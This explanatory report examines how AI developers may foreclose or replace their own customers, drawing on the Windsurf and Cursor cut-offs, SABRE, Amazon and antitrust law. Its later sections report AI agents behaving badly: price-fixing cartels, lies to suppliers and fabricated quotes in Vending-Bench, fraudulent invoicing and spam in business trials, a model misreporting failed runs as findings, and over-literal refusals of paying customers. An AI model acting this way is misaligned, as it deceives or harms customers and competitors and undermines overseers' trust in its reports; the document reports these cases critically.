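Anthropic has gone further and acquired some of the complementary assets itself. In April 2026 it reportedly paid $400 million for Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology start-up. It then built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (September 2026). *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes research partnerships with six organisations, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, and Anthropic's own drug programmes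 for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy.

The muscular dystrophy work came from Mithril Medicine, a one-employee company that Anthropic acquired. Long Yue's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the company's founder used Claude to coordinate contracts and experiments with 11 outside laboratories. In under 18 months he took a treatment from an idea to tests in mice, with positive early results. Human trials could begin in late 2028 at the earliest. He did this work before joining Anthropic, so he was probably using models that any customer could buy.

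Anthropic told Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, that the best way to find the bottlenecks in drug development was to "get deeply involved in real drug programs", a reason for this work that has little to do with secrecy. For example, manufacturing chemists at Enveda, one of its partners, had spent up to 75% of their time on documents. In a test on 1,061 pages, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and 7 they had missed, and cut the reviewers' work from over 25 hours to under 3. Anthropic can use what it learns there to improve a product it sells to other drug companies.

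Anthropic also has a financial motive. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* reported after the company's share sale in November that it was counting on medicine to help sustain its growth.

There is no public evidence on whether Anthropic's own drug researchers use models that other drug companies can't get. Long reports that Anthropic lets trusted outside organisations use its most powerful models for biology with looser safeguards. But the company's staff also have access to models that it hasn't released to anyone.

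Google DeepMind is the clearest case of a developer keeping a scientific model for its own business. In 2021 it spun out Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that develops its own drugs and works with large drug companies. The two companies built AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, and published a description of it in 2024. Academics can use the model, but its licence prohibits commercial use, so a rival drug company can't pay for access. This has not given Isomorphic control of the industry. Other researchers used the published description to build similar models that companies can use, and Isomorphic has yet to bring a drug to market.

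Secret general-purpose models probably help developers' businesses most through programming. Claude Code runs on models that Anthropic also sells to its competitors. But the engineers who improve Claude Code can use a newer internal model, as Anthropic's staff did with Model 2, while engineers at a rival such as Cursor have to use released models. Outsiders can't tell how much of Claude Code's success is due to this advantage.

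## Cutting off customers and entering their markets

Cursor competed with Anthropic's Claude Code while buying many of the models behind its product from Anthropic. A developer that competes with its customers can try foreclosure, which means refusing to sell them its model or selling them a worse one.

In the simplest case, the developer sells access to its model and sees from its invoices which customers are growing fastest. It then launches a product for those customers' users. Once that product is good enough, the developer cuts the customers off, charges them more, slows their service or makes them wait for new models. Users then have a reason to switch to the developer's product even if it is otherwise no better.

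### When foreclosure pays

Suppose a coding app has 1 million users, and the developer that supplies its model makes a profit of $4 a month on each of them. The developer makes $10 a month on each user of its own coding tool. A complete cut-off costs it $4 million a month, so it needs at least 400,000 of the app's users to move to its tool. In general, a cut-off pays if

D × M > Q × m

where Q is the number of people using the app, m is the profit per user from supplying the model, D is the number who move to the developer's tool, and M is the profit on each of those.

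| What the developer does | Users who move to its tool | Profit lost on model sales | Profit gained | Monthly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts off the app when nobody else sells a good model | 600,000 | $4.0 million | $6.0 million | +$2.0 million |
| Cuts off the app when rivals sell equally good models | 100,000 | $4.0 million | $1.0 million | −$3.0 million |
| Withholds only its newest model | 100,000 | $0.6 million | $1.0 million | +$0.4 million |

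In the last row, 150,000 users leave the app and 100,000 of them choose the developer's tool. The developer loses model sales only on the users who leave, because the app keeps buying the older model for everyone else. Withholding a new model can therefore be profitable even when cutting the app off completely would not be. But the developer gains nothing if the app would have paid an extra 40 cents per user for the newest model.

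Economists of the Chicago school have long argued that even a monopolist often has no reason to cut off a customer it competes with. If the app makes $5 a month on each user and can't get a good model elsewhere, the developer can raise the price it charges the app by nearly $5 a month per user. The developer would then make almost $9 million a month from the app, compared with $6 million if it cut the app off.

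The argument is weaker if the app is a future threat. An app with a million users can collect enough data to train its own model, or send its users to a rival's. A developer might give up some profit now to prevent that by cutting the app off. But its other customers might look for a new supplier after seeing this.

### Market shares in coding tools

Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, when programmers were already using its models through Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. About a year later, the three products had roughly equal market shares and together held more than 70% of the market, according to an estimate by the research firm CB Insights cited in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026).

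Some of Claude Code's growth came at the expense of Anthropic's own customers. Bratton reported in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that companies moved to it "en masse" between late 2025 and early 2026, often at the expense of Copilot and Cursor. The data company YipitData found a similar but weaker pattern in Americans' emailed receipts. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, the share of people paying Anthropic directly rose by 34.9 percentage points among 324 people who had cancelled Cursor and by 23.6 points among 1,125 who apparently kept it. Many programmers therefore paid for both.

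Anthropic continued to sell Claude to Cursor during this time, so this was mostly ordinary competition. Cursor kept growing, and in November 2025 it reached $1 billion in annualized revenue and investors valued it at $29.3 billion (Bort, 2025, *Why Cursor’s CEO believes OpenAI, Anthropic competition won’t crush his startup*). Nine months later SpaceX bought it for $60 billion. Cursor had doubled in value despite competition from its main supplier, though SpaceX may have paid more than the business was worth to anyone else.

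### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

Developers' contracts give them grounds to cut off customers who compete with them. Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. Brookings points out that Anthropic could apply this wording to a coding, legal or financial app, because it sells products in all three fields. It has not always done so. For example, it kept supplying the coding app Cursor. Google and OpenAI have narrower terms, which prohibit using their services or outputs to develop competing models.

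In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf, a coding tool, for $3 billion. Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf originally published, said Windsurf had always been willing to pay. Windsurf offered its users a discount on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and let them connect their own Claude accounts. According to The American Bazaar, Windsurf had also not received direct access to Claude 4 at launch, unlike the coding tools Cursor, Copilot and Devin.

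Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude because it was short of computing power and because "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, and Cognition, the company behind Devin, announced that it would buy Windsurf instead. Two days later, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The timing suggests that ownership mattered more than the shortage of computing power.

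Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on 1 August 2025. It said OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that it was doing industry-standard testing and safety work (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking (Ha, 2025, *Anthropic cuts off OpenAI’s access to its Claude models*). OpenAI released GPT-5 six days after the cut-off, so losing Claude did not noticeably delay it.

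In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude. xAI's staff had been using it through Cursor to help develop xAI's own models. An xAI co-founder reportedly told staff that they would be less productive for a while but that the company now had more reason to build its own coding tools.

OpenAI and xAI lost a tool for AI research, rather than a component of a product they sold. Losing a research tool could matter more in the long run if the best models greatly speed up research. But a developer that keeps a model internal denies it to every rival at once, without ending any contracts.

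### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor, proposed 12 November as the end date, and said it would not provide any new models in the meantime. Their contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explained that the company did not trust Musk's businesses to obey its terms. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk's takeover, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". According to the software vendor Beam AI, he said OpenAI accounted for 5% of Cursor's traffic.

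The research firm IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because removing a leading alternative would strengthen Codex, its own coding tool. But the report took the concern about training data seriously too. Cursor could generate large numbers of answers from OpenAI's models to difficult programming tasks, and Cursor's new owner could use them to improve its Grok models.

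The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline in November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, would offer the whole GPT-6 family. The agreement includes stronger protections against misuse of OpenAI's outputs.

This outcome fits OpenAI's stated reason better than it fits a plan to drive programmers to Codex, because better protections would not have moved programmers there. OpenAI may also have concluded that it had little to gain from cutting Cursor off. If only 5% of Cursor's traffic used OpenAI's models, most of Cursor's users could have stayed without noticing much difference.

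Anthropic had responded to OpenAI's announcement by giving Cursor more computing capacity for Claude. It had done the opposite to Windsurf, although a rival developer now owned Cursor too. IDC suggests that Anthropic did not want to risk its access to SpaceX's data centres. If so, a customer can protect itself by controlling something its supplier needs.

### Substitutes and switching costs

Cutting off customers works best when they have no other supplier. But in August 2025, coding tools could switch models easily. On the day GPT-5 came out, Cursor and JetBrains made it their default model in place of Claude Sonnet 4, according to Sacra's *Anthropic's ChatGPT*. GPT-5 cost less than half as much on average and scored slightly higher on a standard coding test.

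A customer that has built its product around one model takes longer to switch, because it must rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests. Letting users connect their own accounts with the model's developer only partly solves the problem, because the app then no longer handles billing or chooses the best model for each task, according to IDC.

There are also few good suppliers. Brookings cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic had 40% of the business market for models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. All three sell coding tools. If each decided separately to stop supplying competitors, an independent app would have to rely on smaller developers, open-weight models or a model of its own.

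Open-weight models lag by a few months, but they limit the damage of being cut off because their developers can't withdraw them. Newer ones can come with restrictions, though. The Chinese developer Z.ai released its flagship model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026 under a licence that requires hosting companies with over $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before offering it commercially, according to the investor Tunguz. A small coding company could still run the model itself.

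A private lead makes all these substitutes less useful. Suppose a developer's coding tool runs on an internal model that is four months ahead of anything on sale. A competing app can switch suppliers, but no supplier sells an equally good model. If customers sign one-year contracts for the tool, the developer could keep them for months after its lead ends.

That strategy would also make the unreleased model harder to keep secret. Customers would notice that the tool could do things no released model could, and rivals could study its answers. A developer could instead use the model only to improve a tool that runs on an older model, as Anthropic's engineers can do with Claude Code. This would be harder to detect but would probably give a smaller advantage.

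### Learning a customer's trade

*Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026) describes another method, in which a developer learns how a business customer works by collecting information from the customer's use of its model, then builds a competing product. For example, thousands of contracts and lawyers' corrections could help a developer train a model to do a law firm's work. Dinneen and Vagle consider software, law and finance especially exposed because what employees in these industries type into a model is close to what their employers sell.

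A developer with enough market power could openly demand this data as a condition of access, while one with less power could take it secretly or exploit a gap in the contract. Today, the developer would usually have to store the data until it trained its next model. Dinneen and Vagle expect the practice to become harder to detect if models can learn continually from conversations without storing them.

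They also acknowledge that it is "unclear whether or to what extent" developers do any of this. They argue mainly that developers have an incentive to, because they need new data and new markets to justify their valuations. An incentive is weak evidence that developers are secretly doing something that would breach contracts and frighten away customers.

OpenAI promises business customers that it will not use their content "to develop or improve the Services" unless they agree. Under Anthropic's terms for business customers, the company "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". Both companies define content to include both customers' inputs and the outputs they receive.

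These definitions may leave out valuable information. A developer might summarise thousands of conversations without showing the summaries to any customer, or record when and how employees use the model. It could also use customers' material to write tests for its models, which may not count as training. Customers would also struggle to discover a breach, because only the developer knows what it trained on. They can reduce the risk by running open-weight models on their own computers or by negotiating contracts that list the permitted uses of their data and prohibit all others.

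Dinneen and Vagle also point out that Anthropic did not make Fable 5 available to organisations that required it to keep none of their data. Anthropic said it kept the data for safety work and did not train on it. The restriction shows that a developer with a sought-after model can change the terms on which customers share information, though it is not evidence that Anthropic misused any data.

A developer might be unable to replace a customer even with a complete record of its prompts, because much expertise is never written down, such as knowing which client will accept a risky deal. A developer can also learn a trade without taking anyone's data, by hiring experienced staff or by openly joining customers' projects, as Anthropic did in drug development. Its own sales figures may be all it needs to choose a market.

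Information also flows the other way, since apps such as Cursor can train models on their users' choices. In November 2025, Cursor claimed that its own models generated more code than almost any other models.

### American Airlines' SABRE system

American Airlines had a similar advantage over its competitors in the 1970s and 1980s. It had worked with IBM to build SABRE, a computer system for booking seats, and from 1976 it installed SABRE terminals in travel agencies. Agents used them to search and book flights on many airlines, so American's rivals were selling tickets through its system.

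American could harm a rival just by pushing its flights off the first screen of the display. In a 1981 study by the airline, travel agents chose the flight on the first line more than half the time and a flight on the first screen 92% of the time, which left only 8% of bookings for flights on later screens.

When a small airline, New York Air, started flying from New York to Detroit in 1981, its flights reportedly sank to the bottom of SABRE's display. Its bookings fell sharply, and it ended all eight of its daily flights on the route. SABRE also reportedly withheld Continental's discount fares on 49 routes where the two airlines competed. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the preferential display was "the competitive raison d'être for having created the system".

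In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, banned airline-owned systems from ranking flights by airline. It also required them to charge all participating airlines the same fees. An owner that compiled booking data had to offer it to competitors. Agents still tended to favour the airline that supplied their system, and a 1988 government study found that the big systems' fees were well above their costs.

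Several airlines also sued American and United, which had a similar system called Apollo. A federal appeals court rejected their antitrust claims in 1991, holding that using power in one market to gain an advantage in another was illegal only if it threatened to create a monopoly there. By then the regulator had imposed restrictions that the airlines could not have won in court.

A developer could give a competitor slower service or later access to new models, harming it without an obvious refusal, just as American Airlines harmed rivals by moving their flights down the screen in SABRE. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the worse service was deliberate or due to a shortage of computing power. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* raised this possibility in 2026, after Anthropic had struggled with capacity for months and restricted some users.

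But a coding company can choose one good model and ignore the others, while an airline could not ignore SABRE, because most travel agencies used a single system, often under a multi-year contract. An airline that left SABRE would have lost easy access to every agency that used it, even if Apollo displayed its flights prominently. An AI developer would have comparable power if many people let its assistant choose what they buy. The assistant could then favour the developer's own products, even if it ran on an ordinary model that rivals could match.

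### Amazon and its sellers' data

Amazon sells goods and also runs a marketplace for independent sellers, whose sales it can see in detail. In April 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees had used this information to develop the company's own brands. One employee had obtained a report on Fortem, a four-person company in Brooklyn that sold an organiser for car boots. The report showed how many organisers Fortem sold, at what price, and how much Amazon earned from each. Amazon launched similar organisers in October 2019.

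Amazon said its policy prohibited using individual sellers' unpublished data in this way, and it opened an internal investigation. However, staff could look at combined data for several sellers. The organiser reportedly counted as having more than one seller, although Fortem had made 99.95% of the sales. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, later told Congress he could not guarantee that nobody had broken the policy.

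The European Commission began investigating Amazon's use of sellers' data in 2019. In 2020 it reached the preliminary view that Amazon was using the data to decide what to sell and at what price. Amazon disagreed, but in December 2022 it made a binding commitment not to use sellers' unpublished data in its competing retail business. Amazon paid no fine, and the Commission made no final finding that it had broken the law. The EU's Digital Markets Act contains a similar ban for the largest online platforms. Dinneen and Vagle note that AI services are not on the Act's list of platform services.

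Amazon's case supports the concern about contracts, because its policy protected individual sellers' data but staff could still study a combined report that was almost entirely about one seller. The case is weaker evidence that such data would let a company take over its customers' markets. Amazon said its own brands made up only about 1% of its retail sales, and it later dropped many of them. However, the data could also help Amazon's much larger business of reselling other companies' brands.

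Amazon's sales reports were easier to use than most AI customers' prompts would be. They listed the product, its price and the number of buyers, and a factory could copy a boot organiser from a photograph. Prompts can reveal more about how a company works, but an AI developer would have to extract that knowledge and build a business around it. Sellers also depended on Amazon to reach shoppers, whereas Cursor had its own users, who could stay when it changed models.

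### Refusals to deal in American law

American law generally lets a company choose its customers. Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means, but having a monopoly is not in itself illegal. A supplier with 40% of a market would not normally count as a monopolist, so a customer cut off by Anthropic would struggle even to begin a case on those figures.

Courts have sometimes limited a monopolist's freedom to refuse to deal with rivals. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It also refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had apparently given up profitable sales to harm a competitor.

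In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court made clear that this exception was narrow. It rejected a claim that Verizon had given competitors poor access to its telephone network, reasoning that companies might invest less if they had to share what they built and that judges were poorly suited to set the terms of sharing.

Microsoft won a case more like those of the coding companies. While developing Windows 95, it let outside programmers use one of the system's features, then withdrew support for it in 1994. Novell, which had owned the word processor WordPerfect, said the withdrawal had delayed WordPerfect and helped Microsoft Word. A federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2013 because Novell had not shown that Microsoft gave up short-term profits by withdrawing support.

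Windsurf would have faced the same problem. It was willing to pay for Claude, but Anthropic was short of computing power and could presumably sell the same capacity to someone else. If Anthropic lost no money by doing so, it did not make the sacrifice of profit that courts look for. A developer that had never sold its internal model would be even safer legally, because it would have no earlier business relationship to end.

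Customers would also find it difficult to challenge a price increase. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), internet providers complained that their supplier charged them high wholesale prices while selling cheaply to its own retail customers, leaving them too little profit. The Supreme Court held that they had no claim if the supplier had no duty to deal with them and its retail prices were not unlawfully low. Cursor and similar companies have made a milder complaint. Palazzolo reported in *The Power of Defaults* that they were suffering because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly kept model prices steady instead of cutting them.

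Antitrust law offers customers little protection against a developer that learns their trade. The developer isn't their competitor before it enters their market, and its entry usually increases competition. Trade-secret law can help if a customer identifies a particular secret and shows that the developer misused it. But much of the developer's advantage may come from ordinary information in millions of prompts, and a court could not easily make the developer remove that information from a trained model.

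### What a non-discrimination rule would do

Brookings supports a proposal by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, an American research group, to ban unreasonable discrimination between similar customers. Such a rule would probably have helped Windsurf, which did not get Claude 4 when Cursor, Devin and Copilot did. Anthropic would have had to justify treating Windsurf differently, perhaps by showing that OpenAI was about to gain control of Windsurf and could train its own models on Claude's answers.

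OpenAI and xAI would have had weaker claims, because companies that build rival models are not in the same position as ordinary customers. SpaceX's case would have been harder to decide, because Cursor was an established customer that nobody had accused of misconduct, but its new owner had previously trained models on OpenAI's outputs.

The rule would affect internal deployment only if it counted the developer's own products as customers. Otherwise, the developer could withhold a model from every outside company and use it in its own coding tool without discriminating between customers. If the rule did count them, the developer would have to offer competitors the same model or stop using it in the tool. Even then, the rule might not cover a model that the developer's engineers use only to write the tool's software.

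Equal prices might not protect competitors either. If a developer charges every coding tool, including its own, $15 per user for its model, its own tool's payment stays within the company, while an independent app has to pay a competitor. The 1984 airline rules had this weakness because they required equal fees but did not cap them.

The rule would also need an exception for safety, since few people would want a law that forced Anthropic to give every competitor Mythos Preview on the same day as its first partners. But a developer could use it to delay a rival's access for commercial reasons. To tell a safety delay from a commercial one, a regulator would need to know what the model could do and who was already using it inside the company.

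## How far cheaper AI labour lets one firm take an industry

A developer could also take over a market by doing the same work for less, without cutting anyone off. Apollo's claim that a few firms could outcompete human-based companies in almost any sector depends on this kind of undercutting. The larger the share of their spending that goes on work AI can do, the further a developer could undercut those companies.

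### A simple cost model

Suppose a share a of an industry's costs pays for work that AI can do, and AI makes that work k times cheaper. The cost of producing one unit, as a fraction of the old cost, becomes

(1 − a) + a/k

If work that AI can do makes up 30% of an industry's costs, and AI makes that work ten times cheaper, total costs fall to 73% of what they were (0.7 + 0.03). If it makes up 70%, they fall to 37% (0.3 + 0.07). Even if AI labour were free, costs could not fall below 70% of their original level in the first industry or 30% in the second.

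The developer's advantage also depends on which models its rivals can buy. A rival's model could be "half as good" in two ways. It might do all the same work but make it only five times cheaper, or it might make work ten times cheaper but be able to do only half of it. For a product that used to cost $100 to make, the costs are:

| | AI could replace 30% of costs | AI could replace 70% of costs |
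|---|---|---|
| Developer with the best model | $73.00 | $37.00 |
| Rival with no AI | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Rival whose model makes the work only five times cheaper | $76.00 | $44.00 |
| Rival whose model can do only half the work | $86.50 | $68.50 |

The developer's costs are 27% or 63% lower than those of a rival with no AI, but only 4% or 16% lower than those of a rival whose model makes the work five times cheaper.

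That rival pays twice as much as the developer for the same AI work, but AI work has become a small part of total costs. If the cost of using each model fell by another 90%, the gap in the second industry would be only 2%, although the developer's model would still cost half as much to use as the rival's.

A rival whose model can't do half the work is at a much greater disadvantage. It still has to pay people to do that half, so its costs are 18% or 85% higher than the developer's. The developer therefore gains far more from being the only firm that can automate a task than from automating it slightly more cheaply than its rivals.

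Rivals' costs also limit the developer's profit. In an industry that used to cost $100 billion a year to run, rivals with the cheaper-work model could supply every customer for $76 billion a year if a is 0.3. A developer that won every customer at that price would make a profit of $3 billion a year, compared with up to $27 billion if its rivals had no AI.

### Bottlenecks

The remaining costs pay for things that AI can't easily replace, and many of them take a long time to obtain:

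| Bottleneck | Example | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona | About three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production |
| Permits | A full environmental review by a US federal agency | 4.5 years on average in 2010–2018 |
| Trials | Testing a new drug in people and getting it approved | About ten years |
| Trust | A security audit of the kind many business customers require | 3–12 months of records |
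| Liability | The claims history that commercial insurers usually ask for | 3–5 years |
| Demand | Customers' existing contracts for business software | Often 1–3 years |

Of these, only the security audit is likely to fit within the seven and a half months between a model's first internal use and the release of an open-weight equivalent. AI can write a permit application in an afternoon, but the agency still has to consult the neighbours. A developer can work on several bottlenecks at once, so the slowest one determines the total delay.

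A developer could save years by buying a company that already has the factory, licences and customers. But the seller would demand a share of the expected gains, and buying a whole industry would take a lot of cash.

A firm with insurance is still liable for its mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about fares. The sum was small, but a developer whose AI replaced every accountant in a country would be responsible for every mistake the AI made in that work.

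Demand can limit a takeover even after the contracts expire, because people don't need many more tax returns when the price falls. If the price of a service falls to 37% of its old level and customers buy 64% more of it, the industry's revenue still falls by 39%, and the firm that takes over the industry gets a much smaller market than the one it entered.

### Software and pharmaceuticals

Software has few of these bottlenecks. Much of the cost is programmers' pay, and a company can send a new version to every customer on the day it is finished. Persuading businesses to move their records and retrain their staff takes longer. But rivals can develop, release and sell software just as fast.

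If AI shortened early research on a drug from four years to one, but trials and approval still took ten, the total would fall from 14 years to 11. That is valuable, but by the time the drug goes on sale, everyone will have AI far better than the model that designed it.

Better predictions of which drugs will work could matter more than speed. Only about 8% of drugs that enter human trials win approval, so a company must test 12 or 13 on average for each success. If AI doubled the approval rate, the company would need to test only about six, which would roughly halve the cost of trials per approved drug.

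A patent on a successful drug would cover only that drug, so rivals could still sell other drugs for the same disease. Novo Nordisk's obesity drug Wegovy won American approval in 2021, and Eli Lilly's competing Zepbound, which uses a different molecule, followed in 2023. Taking over the whole drug industry would require successful drugs for hundreds of diseases.

### AI as an employee

The value of *a* in the cost model depends on how much work AI can do well enough to use. Epoch AI tested this on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the models by the standards it applies to people. In the October 2026 results, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

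Epoch would have rejected or revised each of those pieces if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

By November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

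Work that is 82% right can still save time, but someone has to find and fix the other 18%. Suppose AI does a task for 10% of the old cost, but checking and fixing its work takes another 30% of the old cost. The total is 40%, so k falls from 10 to 2.5. In the industry where a is 0.7, costs then fall to 58% of their old level instead of 37%.

The final improvement that makes an AI's work acceptable is therefore especially valuable. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a developer's internal model reached this standard on many tasks before any public model did, the developer would be in the strong position in the cost model, where rivals can automate only part of the work. However, Epoch is one small research organisation, and its tasks involve more judgment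 than many office jobs.

### AI running a business

Public models are not yet good enough to run even a small company profitably. On 30 November 2026 the start-up Andon Labs gave three leading models $1,000 for each of five businesses, along with bank accounts, web browsers and email. The models had to think of the businesses themselves. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reported the results:

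| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It also turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time, because it applied a rule about delivery within 24 hours too literally.

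Fable 5.2 spent heavily on advertising. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a business selling same-day funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $940 more, almost enough to cover the $1,015 that its five businesses lost. However, the trial lasted only three days, and few human founders would have made a profit in that time either.

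Longer trials have also gone badly. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, with a budget of about $21,000. Mona arranged the electricity, hired staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. But in its first month the café spent over $16,000 and took in only $5,700, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs suspected that Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted in the text it could process at one time.

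*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days and that its AI bill often matched or exceeded the day's takings. The start-up costs don't explain these later results.

Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, which a Claude-based agent manages, opened with $100,000 and had $60,000 five months later. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk there as saying, "It's almost like I'm running the store". An earlier Claude-run vending machine at the Wall Street Journal went bankrupt after reporters talked it into giving away its stock.

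Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test with fewer rules. Seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing and used about $2,800 of computing. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for over $12,000 of work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. Most of the models were idle more than half the time.

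These experiments are strong evidence that a developer could not start thousands of companies today and leave public models to run them. They are less relevant to a developer that has experienced managers make the decisions and uses AI for the rest. An internal model might also avoid many of these mistakes, particularly those caused by poor memory.

### Price-fixing in simulated shops

Models do better in simulations, where they don't have to find real customers. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs an imaginary vending machine business for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. In a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

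Claude models have fixed prices while running simulated businesses. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models and had dropped their other deceptive tactics. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the next model, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It also returned to deception, telling a supplier about a cheaper offer that didn't exist, and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

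That plan is a small version of foreclosure. But Fable 5 lost the competitive test to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so its tactics did not win it the market. Claude Opus 5 later made up quotes from suppliers and broke 11 truces with other models. It paid $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

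The models might behave differently with real customers. Fable 5 sometimes justified its conduct on the grounds that the customers were simulated, though it also called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation". It formed cartels by explicit agreement over email, unlike the trading programs, which colluded tacitly. A real company whose AI sent such emails would risk criminal prosecution, and the emails would be evidence against it.

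### Revenue and jobs in exposed industries

AI has already taken much of the business of Chegg, an American company that sold students homework answers and explanations by subscription. Its revenue fell by about half between 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 2025. In October 2025 Chegg announced that it would cut 45% of its staff, and blamed AI and a loss of visitors from Google, which had begun to answer questions directly on its search page.

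The effect on translators has been smaller. The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions and found that translators' employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that without machine translation, the country would have had about 28,000 more translation jobs by 2023. The number of translators still grew overall.

Freelance writers lost work within months of ChatGPT's release. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI on the marketplace Upwork got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that advertisements for writing and coding work fell 21% relative to those for work that AI could not easily do. Clients can stop posting small jobs immediately, so a new model affects freelancers sooner than employees.

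In software, the clearest job losses are among beginners. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of developers aged 22–25 fell nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers kept their jobs. Higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the fall.

Software companies' sales have held up better than their share prices did in February 2026. Struta (2026), writing for S&P Global, reported that their revenue growth fell from around 30% in 2021–2022 to a low in early 2025, then recovered slightly and levelled off. An investor he interviewed saw no sign that large companies were replacing their software suppliers with programs they had built using AI. But many suppliers charge for each employee who uses their software, so they lose revenue when customers cut staff, whether because of AI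 or for other reasons.

Thomson Reuters, whose shares were among those that fell furthest, published its annual results that same week. Its revenue grew 7% in 2025, excluding acquisitions and currency changes, and it forecast slightly faster growth for 2026. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of Anthropic's plug-ins, because the plug-ins had only just come out and customers with long contracts could not have left yet. But they do show that investors were reacting to expected losses rather than actual ones.

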